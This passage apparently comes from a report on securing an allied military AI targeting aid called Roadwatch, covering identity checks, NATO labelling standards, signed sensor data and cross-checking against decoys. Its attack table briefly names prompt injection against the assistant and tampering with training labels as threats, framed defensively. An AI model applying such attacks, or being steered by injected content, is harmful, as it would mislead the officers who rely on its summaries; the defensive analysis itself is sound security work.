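Major Cole's request also depends on Australia, because the American network relies on an Australian identity system to confirm that he is still a serving officer, that his clearance is current and that his laptop is safe. If Australia is slow to cancel an account, the American check will work correctly but pass the user on false information. Arrington, then performing the duties of the department's chief information officer, told Congress in May 2025 that identity management was the foundation for both zero trust and the networks the United States shares with allies. DOT&E reported no operational testing of the new shared networks in fiscal 2024.

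Labels also have to work across different countries' systems, and NATO has two standards for this. STANAG 4774 defines how to write a confidentiality label that any member's software can read, with fields for the applicable policy, the classification and further restrictions such as who may receive the data. STANAG 4778 defines how to attach the label to a file or message. The attachment can include a digital signature, so that an intruder cannot change "US only" to "all allies" without the change being detectable.

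Countries that share a label format may still interpret the labels differently. One country may let artillery staff see drone footage that another reserves for intelligence officers, and national classifications do not always match. When translation software cannot find a clear match, it will presumably choose the stricter label, and an ally may then miss a warning. Staff can also mislabel reports. If they label 5,000 reports a day and get 1 per cent wrong, 50 reports a day go to the wrong readers or fail to reach the right ones.

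### False reports from genuine sensors

Good access controls would limit many of the attacks in the earlier cases, though to very different degrees:

| Attack | What the controls can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Confine the intruder to one account's permissions | False reports that the account may send |
| Flaw in an application | Keep the intruder in one zone of the network | Everything in that zone |
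| Changed training labels | Restrict who can edit them and record each change | Mistakes and sabotage by authorised staff |
| Prompt injection | Restrict the assistant's files and tools | A distorted summary of permitted files |
| Decoys, roof patterns, harmless drone swarms | Nothing | The whole attack |

The last row is the most serious gap. Suppose the enemy parks ten inflatable tanks in a field and an American drone films them. The drone has a valid certificate, its software is up to date, its operator has the right clearance and the film has the correct label. Every check passes, and Roadwatch reports ten tanks. Access control can verify who sent the film and limit who sees it, but it cannot detect that the tanks are fake.

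Better controls might make such deception more effective if officers come to take "verified" to mean "true". A display could reduce the confusion by showing separately, for each detection, that the film came from the brigade's own drone and how many other sources support it.

### Signatures and second sources

Digital signatures close part of the gap between the sensor and the screen. The drone computes a short fingerprint of each image and signs it with a secret key:

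s = Sign(k, H(m))

Here m is the image together with its time, position and serial number, H(m) is the fingerprint, k is the drone's secret key and s is the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check s. If an intruder changes one pixel, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. If he resends an old image, the receiver can detect the replay from its time and serial number.

Roadwatch's own software would also break the signature, because it crops and rescales every image before passing it to the model. Each stage therefore has to check the signature on what it receives and sign what it passes on. Investigators can then find the stage where something changed, but an attacker who controls one stage can sign false output. An enemy who captures a working drone may be able to use its key until someone revokes it.

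Only comparison with other evidence can expose decoys such as the inflatable tanks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoy fools the camera 10 per cent of the time and a radar 10 per cent of the time. If the two failures are independent, it fools both only 1 per cent of the time. But a good decoy has metal foil inside to reflect radar. If half the decoys that fool the camera also fool the radar, the figure is

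P(both) = P(camera) × P(radar | camera) = 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 per cent

which is still half the risk of relying on the camera alone. Two drones with the same camera and the same detector would add much less.

How the aid should handle disagreement between sources depends on the decision it supports. If it reports a tank only when both sensors agree, decoys are less likely to succeed, but the enemy can hide a real tank by defeating either sensor. If it reports a tank when either sensor finds one, real tanks are harder to hide, but decoys are more likely to succeed. An aid could reasonably use the looser rule to warn troops and the stricter one to recommend a strike.

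Cross-checking also conflicts with least privilege, because the user may not be allowed to read the report that would expose a deception. If the howitzers in the quarry were decoys, the only sign might be the intercept about the farm, which Major Cole would never see. The software could compare his answer with restricted sources in the background and display a message advising him to speak to Captain Reyes before acting. That message would reveal a little about what the Americans know, but an officer about to order a strike on the quarry probably needs it.
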